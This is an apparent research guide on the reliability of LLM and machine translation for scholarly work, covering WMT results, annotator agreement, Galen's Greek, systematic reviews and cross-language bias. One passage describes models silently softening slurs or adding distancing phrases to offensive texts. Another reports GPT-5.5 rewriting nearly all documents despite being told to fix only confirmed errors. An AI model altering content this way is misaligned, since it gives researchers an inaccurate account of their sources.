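The in-house evaluators used almost the same procedure as WMT's annotators but found five times as many errors. On the same 100-point scale, they gave Claude 3.5's translations an average of 76, compared with 88 from WMT's annotators. The choice of annotators and the time they spend therefore seem to matter more than the marking scheme. A near-perfect score from a quick evaluation is weak evidence that a translation has few errors.

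Annotators who mark more errors aren't necessarily doing a better job, since people with more time may also find more to quibble about. Popov and colleagues report that the linguists marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the linguists' errors. The 90% figure is too high because segments where WMT's annotators had marked nothing counted as complete agreement.

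Popov and colleagues measured agreement directly by having three in-house evaluators mark errors in each segment. On average, 59% of the errors that one evaluator marked overlapped with another's marks. The same counting rule applied, so the true figure is probably lower. The study doesn't report this figure for the 13 linguists.

Popov and colleagues propose RATE, a scheme that has fewer error types than MQM, grades severity from 1 to 5, and scores accuracy and fluency separately. The separate scores changed the comparison with human translation. Two machine systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, scored 84 and 82 for accuracy, above the human translation's 81, while the human translation had the highest fluency score, 87. The accuracy result is encouraging for researchers who mainly need to know what a text says, although it comes from one language pair and one set of human translations. Most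 of the team work at Yandex, whose own system came sixth of eight for accuracy.

RATE also adds up the severity of all errors into a single score, but the accuracy score is a better guide to whether a translation is safe to use in research. Five awkward phrases of severity 2 would add 10 points to the total, while a reversed finding of severity 5 would add only 5. In the linguists' data, errors of meaning made up about 42% of the total severity, and nearly all the rest came from problems such as grammar and awkward phrasing.

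Almaghout and colleagues at Apple studied agreement across many more languages, using data from WMT23, WMT25 and a private set covering 70 language pairs. Researchers often treat a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement between people was below that for nearly all languages and kinds of text.

Annotators agreed more on serious errors than on minor ones. In the WMT23 data, the score for agreement on where the errors were was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.45 for major errors, 0.36 for omissions, 0.33 for minor errors, and only 0.10 for which segments had no errors. The segments were long, so nearly all of them contained a phrase that one annotator disliked and another accepted. As translations improve, more of the remaining differences are of this kind, and a ranking of the best systems can depend on who the annotators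 were.

The four LLMs in the study usually agreed with people no better than people agreed with each other. Across WMT25's 44 combinations of language pair and kind of text, Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better in 8 and significantly worse in 20. The other three models did worse than Gemini. All four are older models, and three ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so current models might do better.

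The clearest failure was with Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the human annotators consistently scored these zero, as their instructions required. The LLMs had the same instruction but gave them high scores because the meaning was right. A historian might not mind this mistake, but a linguist building a corpus of Egyptian Arabic would end up with the wrong variety.

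Almaghout and colleagues propose that people and LLMs mark errors together. They cite a 2025 study in which annotators who saw AI suggestions marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without them. An LLM could also help find unreliable human marking. For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human marking agreed no better than chance, but Gemini's marking agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests that the round with less agreement needs checking. But annotators may accept plausible suggestions they would not have made themselves, so agreement could rise without the marking becoming more accurate.

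## Which languages and texts do LLMs translate well?

In recent tests, the best LLMs translated ordinary prose between widely used languages about as well as the human translators did. They do worse on transcribed speech and informal posts, and they can fail completely on a passage full of rare technical terms. When asked to translate into a smaller language, some models write in a neighbouring language instead.

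### Results from WMT25 and WMT26

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems on 30 language pairs, with human judges for about half the pairs. To make the test harder, they used a program to estimate how difficult each news article, social media thread and speech clip would be to translate, and kept the hardest. The English news articles were all opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events.

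Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. In 9 of 15 pairs, at least one machine translation scored clearly higher than the human translation. In the other six, the human translation was in the top group, where scores were too close to separate. This is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because human reference translations vary in quality and annotators who work quickly miss many errors.

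WMT26 covered 23 language pairs and newer models. WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. *In the Blind* analyses the human scores for 16 of the pairs, six of which included human translations. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first overall. Machine translations that people corrected came eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document counted equally.

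The LLM judge that Kim and colleagues used gave the corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and the translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Human annotators put the ones written from scratch first, so the judge probably ranked freer wording too low.

First place overall doesn't prove that the human translators were better than the best models, because annotators didn't judge every system on the same segments. The two can be compared indirectly through the *In the Blind* team's own entry, a set of translations that a program picked from the output of seven models. On the segments they shared, the from-scratch human translations scored 5.7 points higher than this entry on a 100-point scale. Six of the strongest machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored an average of 5.9 points higher than the entry. The two figures cover different languages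 and segments, but they suggest that the best systems and the human translators were about level.

Other models were well behind. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists average WMT26 ranks of 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.6 for GPT-5.5, 17.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 39.8 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The site recommends Command A+, with an average rank of 26, because its eligibility rules exclude every model that did better. The site has no WMT26 score for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

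Asking a model to revise its translation repeatedly doesn't guarantee a better result than using a stronger model. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate every text eight times, revising the previous version each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the versions in pairs and picked a winner. In the human evaluation, the winners scored roughly 1.5 to 3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations. The revisions may still have helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is a different model from the two that produced them.

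Neither competition tested translation into English. Most of the language pairs start from English, so the scores are more relevant to sending a questionnaire abroad than to reading a foreign paper. Translating into English is probably easier, because models are trained on more English than any other language, but a model can misinterpret the source text in either direction.

### Speech, posts and stories

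Kocmi and colleagues found that speech was the hardest kind of text to translate in WMT25 and fiction the easiest. The speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds with automatic transcripts, and they suspect that transcript errors caused much of the difficulty.

The result for fiction is less useful. The organisers picked out the hardest pieces of news, speech and social media, but they didn't have enough fiction to do the same. The English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and the Japanese fiction was two short stories from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly for their accessible style. The result therefore doesn't show that models translate poetry or experimental novels well.

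In WMT26, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshot, mainly speech and social media threads. Human translators working from scratch scored about the same on speech (83.4 on average) as on everything else (83.8). This fits the explanation that transcripts are the problem, because annotators judged the speech translations against the original video. A researcher with recorded interviews or medical consultations should therefore correct the transcript before having it translated.

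The choice of model mattered more for speech than for other texts. The *In the Blind* entry averaged 80 on speech where its program had picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 53 where it had picked one by a smaller open model. The strongest systems scored about 24 points higher than the entry on the second group of clips, so the difficulty of those clips doesn't fully explain the low score. Across all kinds of text, the open models' translations scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems. Researchers who run a small model on their own computer to protect confidential interviews may therefore get less accurate translations. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the program chose these translations for their high automatic scores, and they may not be typical of the models.

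### Smaller languages

The table gives approximate scores for the six strong systems when translating from English into eight languages. Each figure is the *In the Blind* entry's score plus the six systems' average lead over it.

| Target language | Average score of six strong systems | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 88.5 | 198 |
| Ukrainian | 84.6 | 198 |
| Icelandic | 82.5 | 192 |
| Armenian | 82.2 | 198 |
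| Kazakh | 81.5 | 181 |
| Estonian | 80.3 | 172 |
| Belarusian | 76.5 | 136 |
| German | 69.0 | 68 |

These scores are not a sound basis for ranking languages, because different annotators judged each language and the mix of texts varied. German scores below Kazakh in the table, but models are very unlikely to write German worse, since it is one of the best-documented languages in the world. Annotators who knew Armenian, Kazakh or Icelandic generally rated the best systems' translations above "good" (66 on the ESA scale).

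These languages all have millions of speakers or, like Icelandic and Estonian, a state that uses them. The good scores may not hold for the smallest languages in WMT26, which were Ladin and Ligurian, from Italy, and Northern Sámi. None of the 16 language pairs in the analysis includes them.

A translation into a smaller language can also be in the wrong language altogether. While building their entry, the *In the Blind* team had up to 26 translations of each document and at first let two automatic quality metrics choose the best. A language-identification program then found that many of the winners were not in the language the team had asked for:

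- Of 198 documents for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian.
- Of 198 for Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.
- Of 198 for Armenian, 14 were in another language, again nearly always Russian.

Belarusian is closely related to Russian, but Kazakh is a Turkic language and Armenian has its own alphabet. All three have a neighbouring language with far more text for models to learn from. The Egyptian Arabic translations in the previous section show the same drift towards a better-documented variety, since most of them were in Modern Standard Arabic.

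These counts don't show how often a typical model makes this mistake, because the translations were chosen from many candidates using metrics that scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. The team solved the problem by lowering the score of any translation that the program identified as the wrong language. This had a small drawback, because the program sometimes misidentified Indonesian as Malay, which lowered the scores of correct translations.

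### Galen's Greek

The most detailed test of translation from a historical language used the writings of the Greek physician Galen (about 129 to 216). In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages of about 215 words into English. Newer models have since replaced all three.

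Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, which explains Galen's theory of the body in connected arguments and has two recent English translations. The other ten came from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of thousands of recipes, mostly for plasters to treat wounds. Nobody had translated it into English, and the best available Greek edition, from 1827, contains errors.

At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They looked only at accuracy and terminology, not style. They used the usual MQM penalties for minor and major errors and added a critical level worth 25 points. Each translation's score was 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words, so one critical error in a 300-word translation would lower the score by about 8 points.

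| Model | *On Mixtures*: score | Critical errors | *Composition of Drugs*: score | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 4 | 74.9 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 0 | 81.2 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 1 | 83.4 | 15 |

Critical errors made up 2.9% of all errors in the translations of *On Mixtures* (5 of 170) and 21.5% in those of the drug book (57 of 265). Most of the critical errors in the drug book translations (40 of 57) came from two of its ten passages. On one of these passages, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, while Claude scored 22 and Gemini scored 66. Without the two passages, the average score for the drug book was 91.4, not far below the 95.2 for *On Mixtures*.

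The average makes the remaining passages look safer than they were. Zainaldin and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a single critical error fails a translation. Under this rule, 87% of the translations from *On Mixtures* passed, but only 43% of those from the drug book did. Even without a third difficult passage, the drug book's pass rate was only 62%. The strict rule is the better guide for readers without Greek, because they can't tell which sentence contains the critical error. A specialist who can correct the error may still find the translation useful.

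Terminology caused 75% of the errors in the drug book and 44% in *On Mixtures*. Of the 57 critical errors, 20 involved minerals and 15 involved plants. Scholars aren't sure what some of these terms mean, but other terms, such as the word for sage, have a settled English equivalent. The models sometimes spelled an unfamiliar Greek word in English letters, which at least shows the reader that there is a problem, whereas a wrong plant name given without any sign of doubt doesn't.

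Zainaldin and colleagues tested whether rare words predicted failure by looking up each passage's vocabulary in a collection of 10 million words of mostly literary Greek. They counted a word as rare if it appeared there fewer than 50 times. In the two failed passages, 41% and 43% of the words were rare, and no other passage exceeded 24%. In the drug book, passages with a larger share of rare words tended to get lower translation scores (a correlation of −0.97).

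That correlation depends heavily on the two failed passages. Without them it weakens to −0.71 and rests on only eight passages. Anything else the two had in common, such as long lists of ingredients, could produce a similar correlation. The method still looks useful for finding the worst passages in a long work, since it needs only the Greek text and a word count. It is less reliable for choosing between two passages with moderately difficult vocabulary.

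The models might also have done better on *On Mixtures* because its published translations were in their training data. Their translations of it shared far more wording with the reference translations than those of the drug book did, even with the three hardest passages left out. However, *On Mixtures* had two reference translations to match and the drug book only one, which alone would produce some of this difference. Training data also can't easily explain why the models did well on most of the drug book, which had no English translation for them to learn from.

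GPT-5's worst translation scored 73 on COMET, an automatic metric, while the passages in the drug book that did not fail averaged about 77, so the score would have been little help in spotting the failure.

### Modern technical terms and questionnaires

Rare terms are also a problem in modern languages. Kocmi and colleagues report that even the best systems in WMT25 had trouble with specialist terminology, non-standard writing, and grammatical gender in some languages. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings of a separate terminology task under the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". This fits the results of the Last Translation Benchmark, so a researcher who supplies a glossary is probably doing the part that is hardest for models.

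Zainaldin and colleagues suggest telling the model to keep the original word for uncertain terms and put its best guess in brackets, as human translators of Greek medicine often do. They haven't tested this, but it would mark as doubtful some errors that readers would otherwise miss.

Questionnaires need particular care because small changes in meaning affect the answers. Suppose an English item asks patients how often they had "trouble sleeping" and the translation asks how often they "slept too little". Someone who lies awake for hours but then sleeps in would answer the two questions differently. Every patient would answer the altered question, so the error would not average out.

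### Errors that fluent text hides

How often a translation drops a sentence, adds something or loses a "not" depends on the text and the model. In the Galen study, the specialists marked 435 errors, including 83 mistranslations but only 17 additions and 9 omissions. The passages were short, however, and a model may be more likely to skip something in a long document.

*In the Blind* reports that 86% of the numbers, web addresses, hashtags and account names in the source appeared unchanged in the selected translations. Some of the other 14% were probably harmless, such as a figure written out as a word, but a researcher translating a table of results would want to check each one.

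The team then asked GPT-5.5 to improve the selected translations. With either of two prompts that let it rewrite or merge versions, the share fell to 83% or 84%. GPT-5.5 also changed nearly every document and left more than 20 of them in the wrong language. With a stricter prompt, which named the language to avoid and told it to change only confirmed errors, the share rose to 91%, but GPT-5.5 still changed over 98% of the documents. Someone who asks a model to polish a translation therefore has to check the whole polished version again.

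People who correct machine translations also seem to miss serious errors. In WMT26, corrected machine translations had fewer marked errors per segment than translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). About a fifth of the marks in the corrected translations were placed between characters instead of on text, compared with 8% in those from scratch. Annotators probably used these marks for omissions. If so, correctors overlooked more omissions than translators made when working from scratch, perhaps because the machine's version already read well. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the two groups of translations did not cover exactly the same segments.

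A model may also change a passage because its content is offensive or disturbing. A refusal to translate a racist speech or a description of torture is annoying but obvious. It is worse if the model replaces a slur with a milder word or adds a phrase that distances the speaker from the claim. A historian of propaganda could then underestimate how violent the language was, and a study that counts insults would count too few.

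WMT26 can't show how common this is, because annotators did not record the type of each error. The programme does include a test set by Lisa Vasileva for refusals, unrequested extra text and hallucinations in LLM translation, which covers part of the problem. It makes sense to state in the prompt that the translation is for research and must keep offensive wording and tone. WMT26 tested instructions about style, such as reproducing slang and exaggerated spelling, and counted failures to follow them as errors.

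### Long documents

WMT now gives systems whole documents instead of single sentences, so they can use context. These documents are still short by research standards. In WMT25, the English news articles averaged about 640 words, and the longest English documents were two story chapters of about 5,000 words each. High WMT scores don't show that a model can translate a 300-page book without losing anything.

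In a long text, a model may translate the same term in different ways. The specialists in the Galen study found 20 errors of this kind, even though each passage was only a paragraph long. Fourteen of them were in *On Mixtures*, where a reader has to follow the same concepts through an argument. If a model changes its word for a concept halfway through, the reader may think Galen is discussing something new. Consistency between passages is likely to be worse when a model translates each one separately, but Zainaldin and colleagues didn't measure it.

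Feeding in a whole book at once avoids that separation, but models lose track of very long texts. A reasonable compromise is to translate a chapter at a time and give the model the same list of key terms with every chapter. Comparing the number of paragraphs in each translated chapter with the original is a quick way to notice a missing one.

### Summaries in another language

Researchers often ask for an English summary of a paper in another language instead of a full translation. The model can then misread the original, select the wrong points or misstate them in English. If 10% of summaries contained a translation error and 10% contained a summarising error, and the two were independent, 19% would contain at least one. In practice the errors may overlap, because a confusing passage is hard both to translate and to summarise.

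*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM benchmark that covers 30 languages and has five tasks, one of which is summarizing a text in a different language. The paper's subtitle mentions "persistent hurdles" in both writing the text and evaluating it. Evaluating these summaries is hard because a checker needs to read both languages and judge what the summary should have included.

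The cause of an error is also harder to find. Suppose the light-therapy abstract had been in Japanese and the English summary said "Light therapy lengthens sleep in people with insomnia", omitting "may", "older" and "mild". The model could have mistranslated the Japanese, or translated it correctly and dropped those words to save space. A reader who doesn't know Japanese can't tell which, or even that anything is missing.

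Asking for a full translation first and then a summary makes it easier to tell which step introduced an error. If the translation has "may lengthen" and the summary has "lengthens", the error is in the summary, and a reader can correct it without knowing Japanese. But if the translation already has "lengthens", the summary will repeat the error, and comparing the two English texts won't reveal it. Including the Japanese text in the summary prompt could allow the model to detect the mistranslation, although the reader still has to rely on the model to do so.

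## Do research results survive machine translation?

Research findings often survive translation errors, because many errors don't affect the part of the text the researcher uses. Studies that count words or sort documents by topic usually get similar results from machine and human translations. Data extracted from translated trial reports are less reliable. Comparisons between countries carry an extra risk, because a program that makes more mistakes in one language can make countries appear to differ when they don't. Most published tests used Google Translate or similar tools, not LLMs.

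### How this differs from translation quality

Suppose a translation of the light-therapy abstract turns "may lengthen sleep" into "lengthens sleep". Someone counting trials about insomnia would still count this one correctly, but someone studying how cautiously researchers write would record a firm claim where the original had a hedge. The translation's quality score would be the same for both studies, so it can't show which one the error affects.

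A correct translation can also lead to a wrong result. *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, a guide to validating text analysis in several languages, explains that a comparison works only if the measure captures the same thing in each language. The word "socialism" is easy to translate, but it can recall dictatorship in parts of Eastern Europe and serve as a general insult in conservative American politics. Swearing tends to draw on sex in Russian and on excrement in German, while Americans often abbreviate swear words or blank out letters. Searching translated comments for a list of American swear words could wrongly show less swearing in one country than another, even if every translation is correct.

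Few researchers seem to check whether their data are comparable across languages. The guide draws on a review of 854 quantitative text studies from 2016 to 2020, only about 5% of which discussed or showed whether their way of preparing texts made the data comparable.

The most direct test is to run the whole analysis on both the originals and the translations and compare the findings. This takes more work than scoring a translation, and it requires people who can analyse the originals. Many tests compare only the data that go into the analysis.

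### Extracting data from translated trials

Systematic reviewers often leave out trials in other languages, most commonly because translation costs too much, and this can bias a review. *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (Balk, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Google Translate could solve the problem.

They took ten trials in each of five languages. Two fluent readers extracted data from each original, and their reconciled answers became the standard. Two researchers who didn't know the language then extracted the same items from the translation. These researchers came from a pool of eight, who also extracted data from ten English trials so that the analysis could allow for extraction mistakes not caused by translation. The table gives the percentage of items on the extraction form that reached each level of accuracy.

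| Original language | Items correct more than half the time | Items correct over 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 93 | 30 |
| German | 89 | 22 |
| Japanese | 89 | 19 |
| French | 85 | 26 |
| Chinese | 78 | 41 |

Chinese had both the most items that extractors usually got wrong and the most that they almost never got wrong, so an average would be misleading. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of item. It was mostly above 85% for study design and above 70% for descriptions of the treatment, but it varied widely for outcomes and results, which are the data a meta-analysis needs. In every language except Spanish, extractors were significantly more likely to get outcome descriptions and results wrong than with English trials.

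Translation matters even for numbers, because an extractor has to know which group, outcome and time point each number belongs to. Some tables were also images that Google Translate couldn't process, so the extractors had to use them untranslated. Current LLMs can read images, which should make this less of a problem.

With all languages combined, the extractors were about as accurate when they doubted a translation as when they trusted it (76% to 79%). With Chinese papers, they were more accurate when they had little confidence (88%) than when they had more (73%). French was the exception, with 94% accuracy when confidence was strong and 67% when it was not. Reviewers therefore can't count on catching the errors by sending only the doubtful papers to a human translator.

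The test was harsher than a real review because the trials covered random topics that the extractors didn't necessarily know, and because the two extractors never compared their answers. Ten papers per language are too few to show that Google Translate handled Spanish better than Chinese.

Balk and colleagues didn't test whether the errors would have changed a review's conclusions. The effect depends on which items are wrong and how many trials the review includes. An error in a trial's funding source wouldn't change the average result, but swapping the trial's two groups could. Suppose a review averages ten equally weighted trials, each of which found that light therapy added 15 minutes of sleep. If the reviewers swap the groups in one translated trial, it counts as a 15-minute loss, and the average falls to 12 minutes. In a review of three such trials, the same mistake would cut the average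 to 5 minutes.

They suggest running the analysis with and without the translated trials. This shows how much the conclusion depends on those trials, but not whether a different result comes from translation errors or from real differences between the trials. They also warn that a bad translation can make a well-reported trial look badly reported. A reviewer who can't follow how the researchers assigned patients to groups may then mark the trial down.

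These error rates are now mainly of historical interest, because machine translation has improved so much. Jackson, Kuriyama and colleagues (2019) returned to the question in a short letter, *The Accuracy of Google Translate for Abstracting Data From Non-English-Language Trials*, but that too predates LLM translation. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with a current LLM. Giving a model the untranslated paper isn't necessarily safer, since a test that Gong and colleagues cite found much lower sensitivity for non-English papers.

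### What reviewers do in practice

Readers of a systematic review often can't tell whether the reviewers translated any studies. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024, most of them by Cochrane. Reviewers had translated studies in about a quarter of the reviews and stated that they had not in 12%. In the remaining 64% or so, it was unclear.

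Of the 2,271 reviews, 482 used human translators and 93 used translation tools, usually Google Translate. About a third of those 93 used the tool only for screening (deciding which studies to include) and relied on people for data extraction when necessary. About a fifth reported using it for data extraction. Nearly two fifths either mentioned the tool only in places such as appendices or didn't specify which step they had used it for. None of the reviews reported using an LLM for any task, though most date from before LLMs were widely available.

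Using machine translation only for screening makes sense, given how often results went wrong in the test by Balk and colleagues. But screening errors are harder to notice, because a wrongly excluded trial disappears from the review. In a pilot study they cite, people who used Google Translate to screen 11 German papers agreed on whether to include a paper only 73% of the time.

The Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* (Todhunter-Brown, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) describes its use of machine translation in more detail than most. Half of its 267 trials took place in China, and the team used Google Translate on sections of some Chinese papers, both for screening and for data extraction. A Chinese-speaking member of the team then checked a random 10% of the data extracted from those papers and found no serious errors.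 The team also consulted Chinese speakers whenever a translation was unclear. The papers mostly gave their results in tables with ordinary numerals, which helped.

The check is more reassuring if the 10% contained a lot of data. If someone checks 100 items and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. With only 10 items, it could be as high as 26%. The check also couldn't reveal trials the team had wrongly excluded, a risk Todhunter-Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

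English written by people also caused problems. Some Chinese trials were described as "random" in the English abstract when the Chinese text described something different. In several papers Chinese researchers published in English, the team couldn't tell whether "standing up training" meant practising balance while standing or practising getting up from a seat. Two team members, one a Chinese-speaking physiotherapist, had to decide together what the researchers had probably meant.

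### Counting words and finding topics

Political scientists often translate speeches or news articles into English and then analyse them with a bag-of-words method, which counts the words in each text and ignores their order. A topic model uses these counts to group words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics, then estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic.

de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher (2018), in *No Longer Lost in Translation*, tested both methods on European Parliament debates from 2007 to 2011. They had Google Translate turn the Danish, French, German, Polish and Spanish versions into English, and compared the results with the official English text.

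The word counts were very similar, averaging 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the languages differed little (from 0.913 for Polish to 0.929 for Spanish). The topic models agreed somewhat less. The correlation between a document's topics in the two versions averaged 0.83 for Spanish and 0.75 for French. De Vries and colleagues also compared how each topic was spread across the documents. That correlation averaged about 0.70, but some topics, all with very few documents, scored far lower. A study of what the parliament mostly discussed would therefore probably reach the same conclusion from either version, but a study of a rarely discussed topic might not.

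Bag-of-words methods tolerate bad translation partly because they discard so much of the text. Before counting words, researchers usually remove the most common ones, often including "not". "Light therapy lengthens sleep" and "Light therapy does not lengthen sleep" then differ little or not at all. A translation that loses the "not" hardly affects a topic model, but it would ruin a study of which politicians supported a proposal.

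The debates may also have been unusually easy to translate. Developers use this collection to train translation systems, and Google may have trained its own on it. Many of the non-English texts were also human translations, some of them from English, so Google was translating some speeches back into their original language. But de Vries and colleagues ran the test in 2016, just before Google introduced neural translation, so a newer system might do better.

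Free translation models that researchers can download also seem to work about as well as commercial services for topic modeling and for classifying political texts. A researcher can record the exact version of a downloaded model so that others can run it again later, while a company may change an online service at any time.

De Vries and colleagues were less sure about sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is. If some words gain emotion in translation and others lose it at random, the errors should mostly cancel out over a long document, but they didn't know whether the errors were random.

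### When translated text scores higher

A computer program can do better on machine-translated text than on text written by people, even though the translation has lost some detail. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found this using 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents, which professional UN translators had produced in matching Arabic, English and Spanish versions. They also translated the sentences with four machine translation tools, including DeepL and Google Translate.

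They then trained ConfliBERT, a language model for texts about political conflict, separately on each version. One task was to decide whether a sentence was relevant to conflict or cooperation, and another was to recognise verbal conflict. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Language | UN version | Best machine translation |
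|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Arabic | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Relevance | English | 0.929 | 0.927 |
| Relevance | Spanish | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| Verbal conflict | Arabic | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| Verbal conflict | English | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Verbal conflict | Spanish | 0.870 | 0.862 |

Across all six tasks and three languages, a machine translation scored higher than the UN version in 14 of 18 comparisons. The margins were small, the largest being 0.027 for verbal conflict in Arabic. The comparison also favours machine translation, because the UN version was compared with the best of four machine translations, or the best of eight in English, where the tools translated from both Arabic and Spanish. With that many translations, one will often score higher by chance.

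Even a tie would be surprising if machine translation only damaged the text. Osorio and colleagues attribute the scores to a loss of vocabulary. In all three languages, the machine translations used fewer different words than the UN versions. In Arabic and English, they also had a smaller share of rare words (those outside the 5,000 most common). A regression on the relevance task suggested that rare words influenced ConfliBERT's confidence more than features such as sentence structure did.

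Translation could raise a classifier's score without adding any information, by removing differences in wording that the task doesn't need. In an invented example, the original documents refer to "militiamen", "insurgents", "gunmen" and "paramilitaries", and a tool translates all four as "fighters". The classifier then has to learn one word instead of four to recognise an armed attack, so it makes fewer mistakes. But a researcher who wants to know which groups the UN calls insurgents can't find out from the translations.

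A high score therefore doesn't show whether a translation has kept what matters for other questions, and more uniform wording is harmless for some purposes. The evidence of loss comes from the vocabulary counts, which are less clear for Spanish. In Spanish, three of the four tools used a larger share of generally rare words than the UN translators did, so the explanation fits Arabic and English better.

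ConfliBERT was trained and tested on the same version of the text each time. Osorio and colleagues warn that a model trained on simplified translations may do worse on original documents or on another translation tool's output, so researchers also need to be careful about reusing such a classifier.

Automatic quality metrics were a poor guide to choosing a translation tool. In each language, the tool that scored best on most of them produced the best machine translations for at most two of the six tasks.

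This narrowing may especially affect words for certainty and doubt. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, compared human translations of three classic Russian novels with Google's. Google used a smaller range of words for certainty and doubt, and the difference was statistically significant. They also studied questions that journalists had asked the Russian president at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015. From one presidential term to the next, the range of positive, negative and uncertain words changed in the original Russian, changed more in the human translation, and changed most in Google's. A researcher working from Google's version could have overestimated how much the tone of the questions had shifted.

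This evidence is only suggestive because the texts were few and all Russian, and the paper's counts of different words in the novels don't add up to its printed totals. LLMs might have the same problem, since they tend to choose probable wording, but neither Comstock and colleagues nor Osorio and colleagues tested an LLM as a translator.

### Errors that differ between languages

Translation errors do the most damage to a comparison when they are more common in one language than in the other. Suppose a researcher uses English translations to measure how often politicians in countries A and B hedge their claims. In A's language, 90% of hedged sentences keep their hedge in translation, and 5% of the other sentences gain one. If the researcher makes no further mistakes, the formula for an imperfect hallucination detector also gives the measured share of hedged sentences:

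measured share = true share × 0.90 + (1 − true share) × 0.05

The table shows what happens if B's translations are equally good, and what happens if only 70% of B's hedges survive.

| Hedges that survive in B | True share in A | True share in B | Measured in A | Measured in B | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 20% | 30.5% | 22.0% | 8.5 points |
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 0 |
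| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 6 points |

In the first row, the errors shrink a real difference from 10 points to 8.5. In the second, there is no real difference, and the errors don't create one. In the third, politicians in the two countries are equally cautious, but those in B appear less so. The same kind of error could also hide a real difference. If politicians in B hedged about 39% of their sentences, they would look only as cautious as those in A.

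A larger sample helps with the blurring but makes the researcher more confident in the false difference. With 1,000 sentences from each country, the 95% interval around the 6-point difference runs from about 2 to 10 points. With 10,000, it runs from about 5 to 7.

Comparisons within one language are usually safer, because the same error rates apply throughout. They stop being safe if the translation tool changes during the project or the writing becomes harder to translate. For example, a researcher who adds new speeches to a corpus every year could mistake a change in the translations caused by a software update for a political trend.

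The same problem affects tests of LLMs. A model that correctly answers Thellmann and colleagues' Slovenian exam question, which has metres instead of feet, will be marked wrong if the answer key still follows the English version. Enough errors like this would make the model look worse at Slovenian than it is.

Translation errors are hard to identify in a systematic review because language and country often go together. Todhunter-Brown and colleagues found signs that rehabilitation had larger benefits in trials from China than elsewhere. They think a likely reason is that the Chinese trials treated people sooner after a stroke, and mistranslation is a less plausible explanation because the results were mostly in numerals. But if mistranslation had inflated the results of the Chinese-language papers, it would have produced the same pattern. Comparing Chinese trials published in Chinese with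 those published in English would help separate the two explanations, although the kinds of trial that reach English-language journals may also differ.

For text analysis, the researcher needs a separate error rate for each language, so people have to code a sample of the originals in every language. In the third row of the table, an average of 80% of hedges survive across the whole corpus, but you can't tell from that average that the difference between the countries is false.

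## How can a researcher check generated text, and does checking work?

Comparing generated text with its source works fairly well as a check, but just reading the output for anything that looks wrong works badly. No single check catches every kind of error, and most miss omissions. The most dependable checks are looking up the passage in the source and, for translations, asking someone who reads the original language. These also take the most time, so a researcher has to decide which parts of the output need them.

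### Do readers notice errors?

People can miss an error in a summary even when they saw the events themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. One or two days later, the participants read an accurate or a misleading summary and took a memory test. The misleading summaries replaced a stop sign with a yield sign, or the reverse. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 328 participants remained after attention checks, and 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

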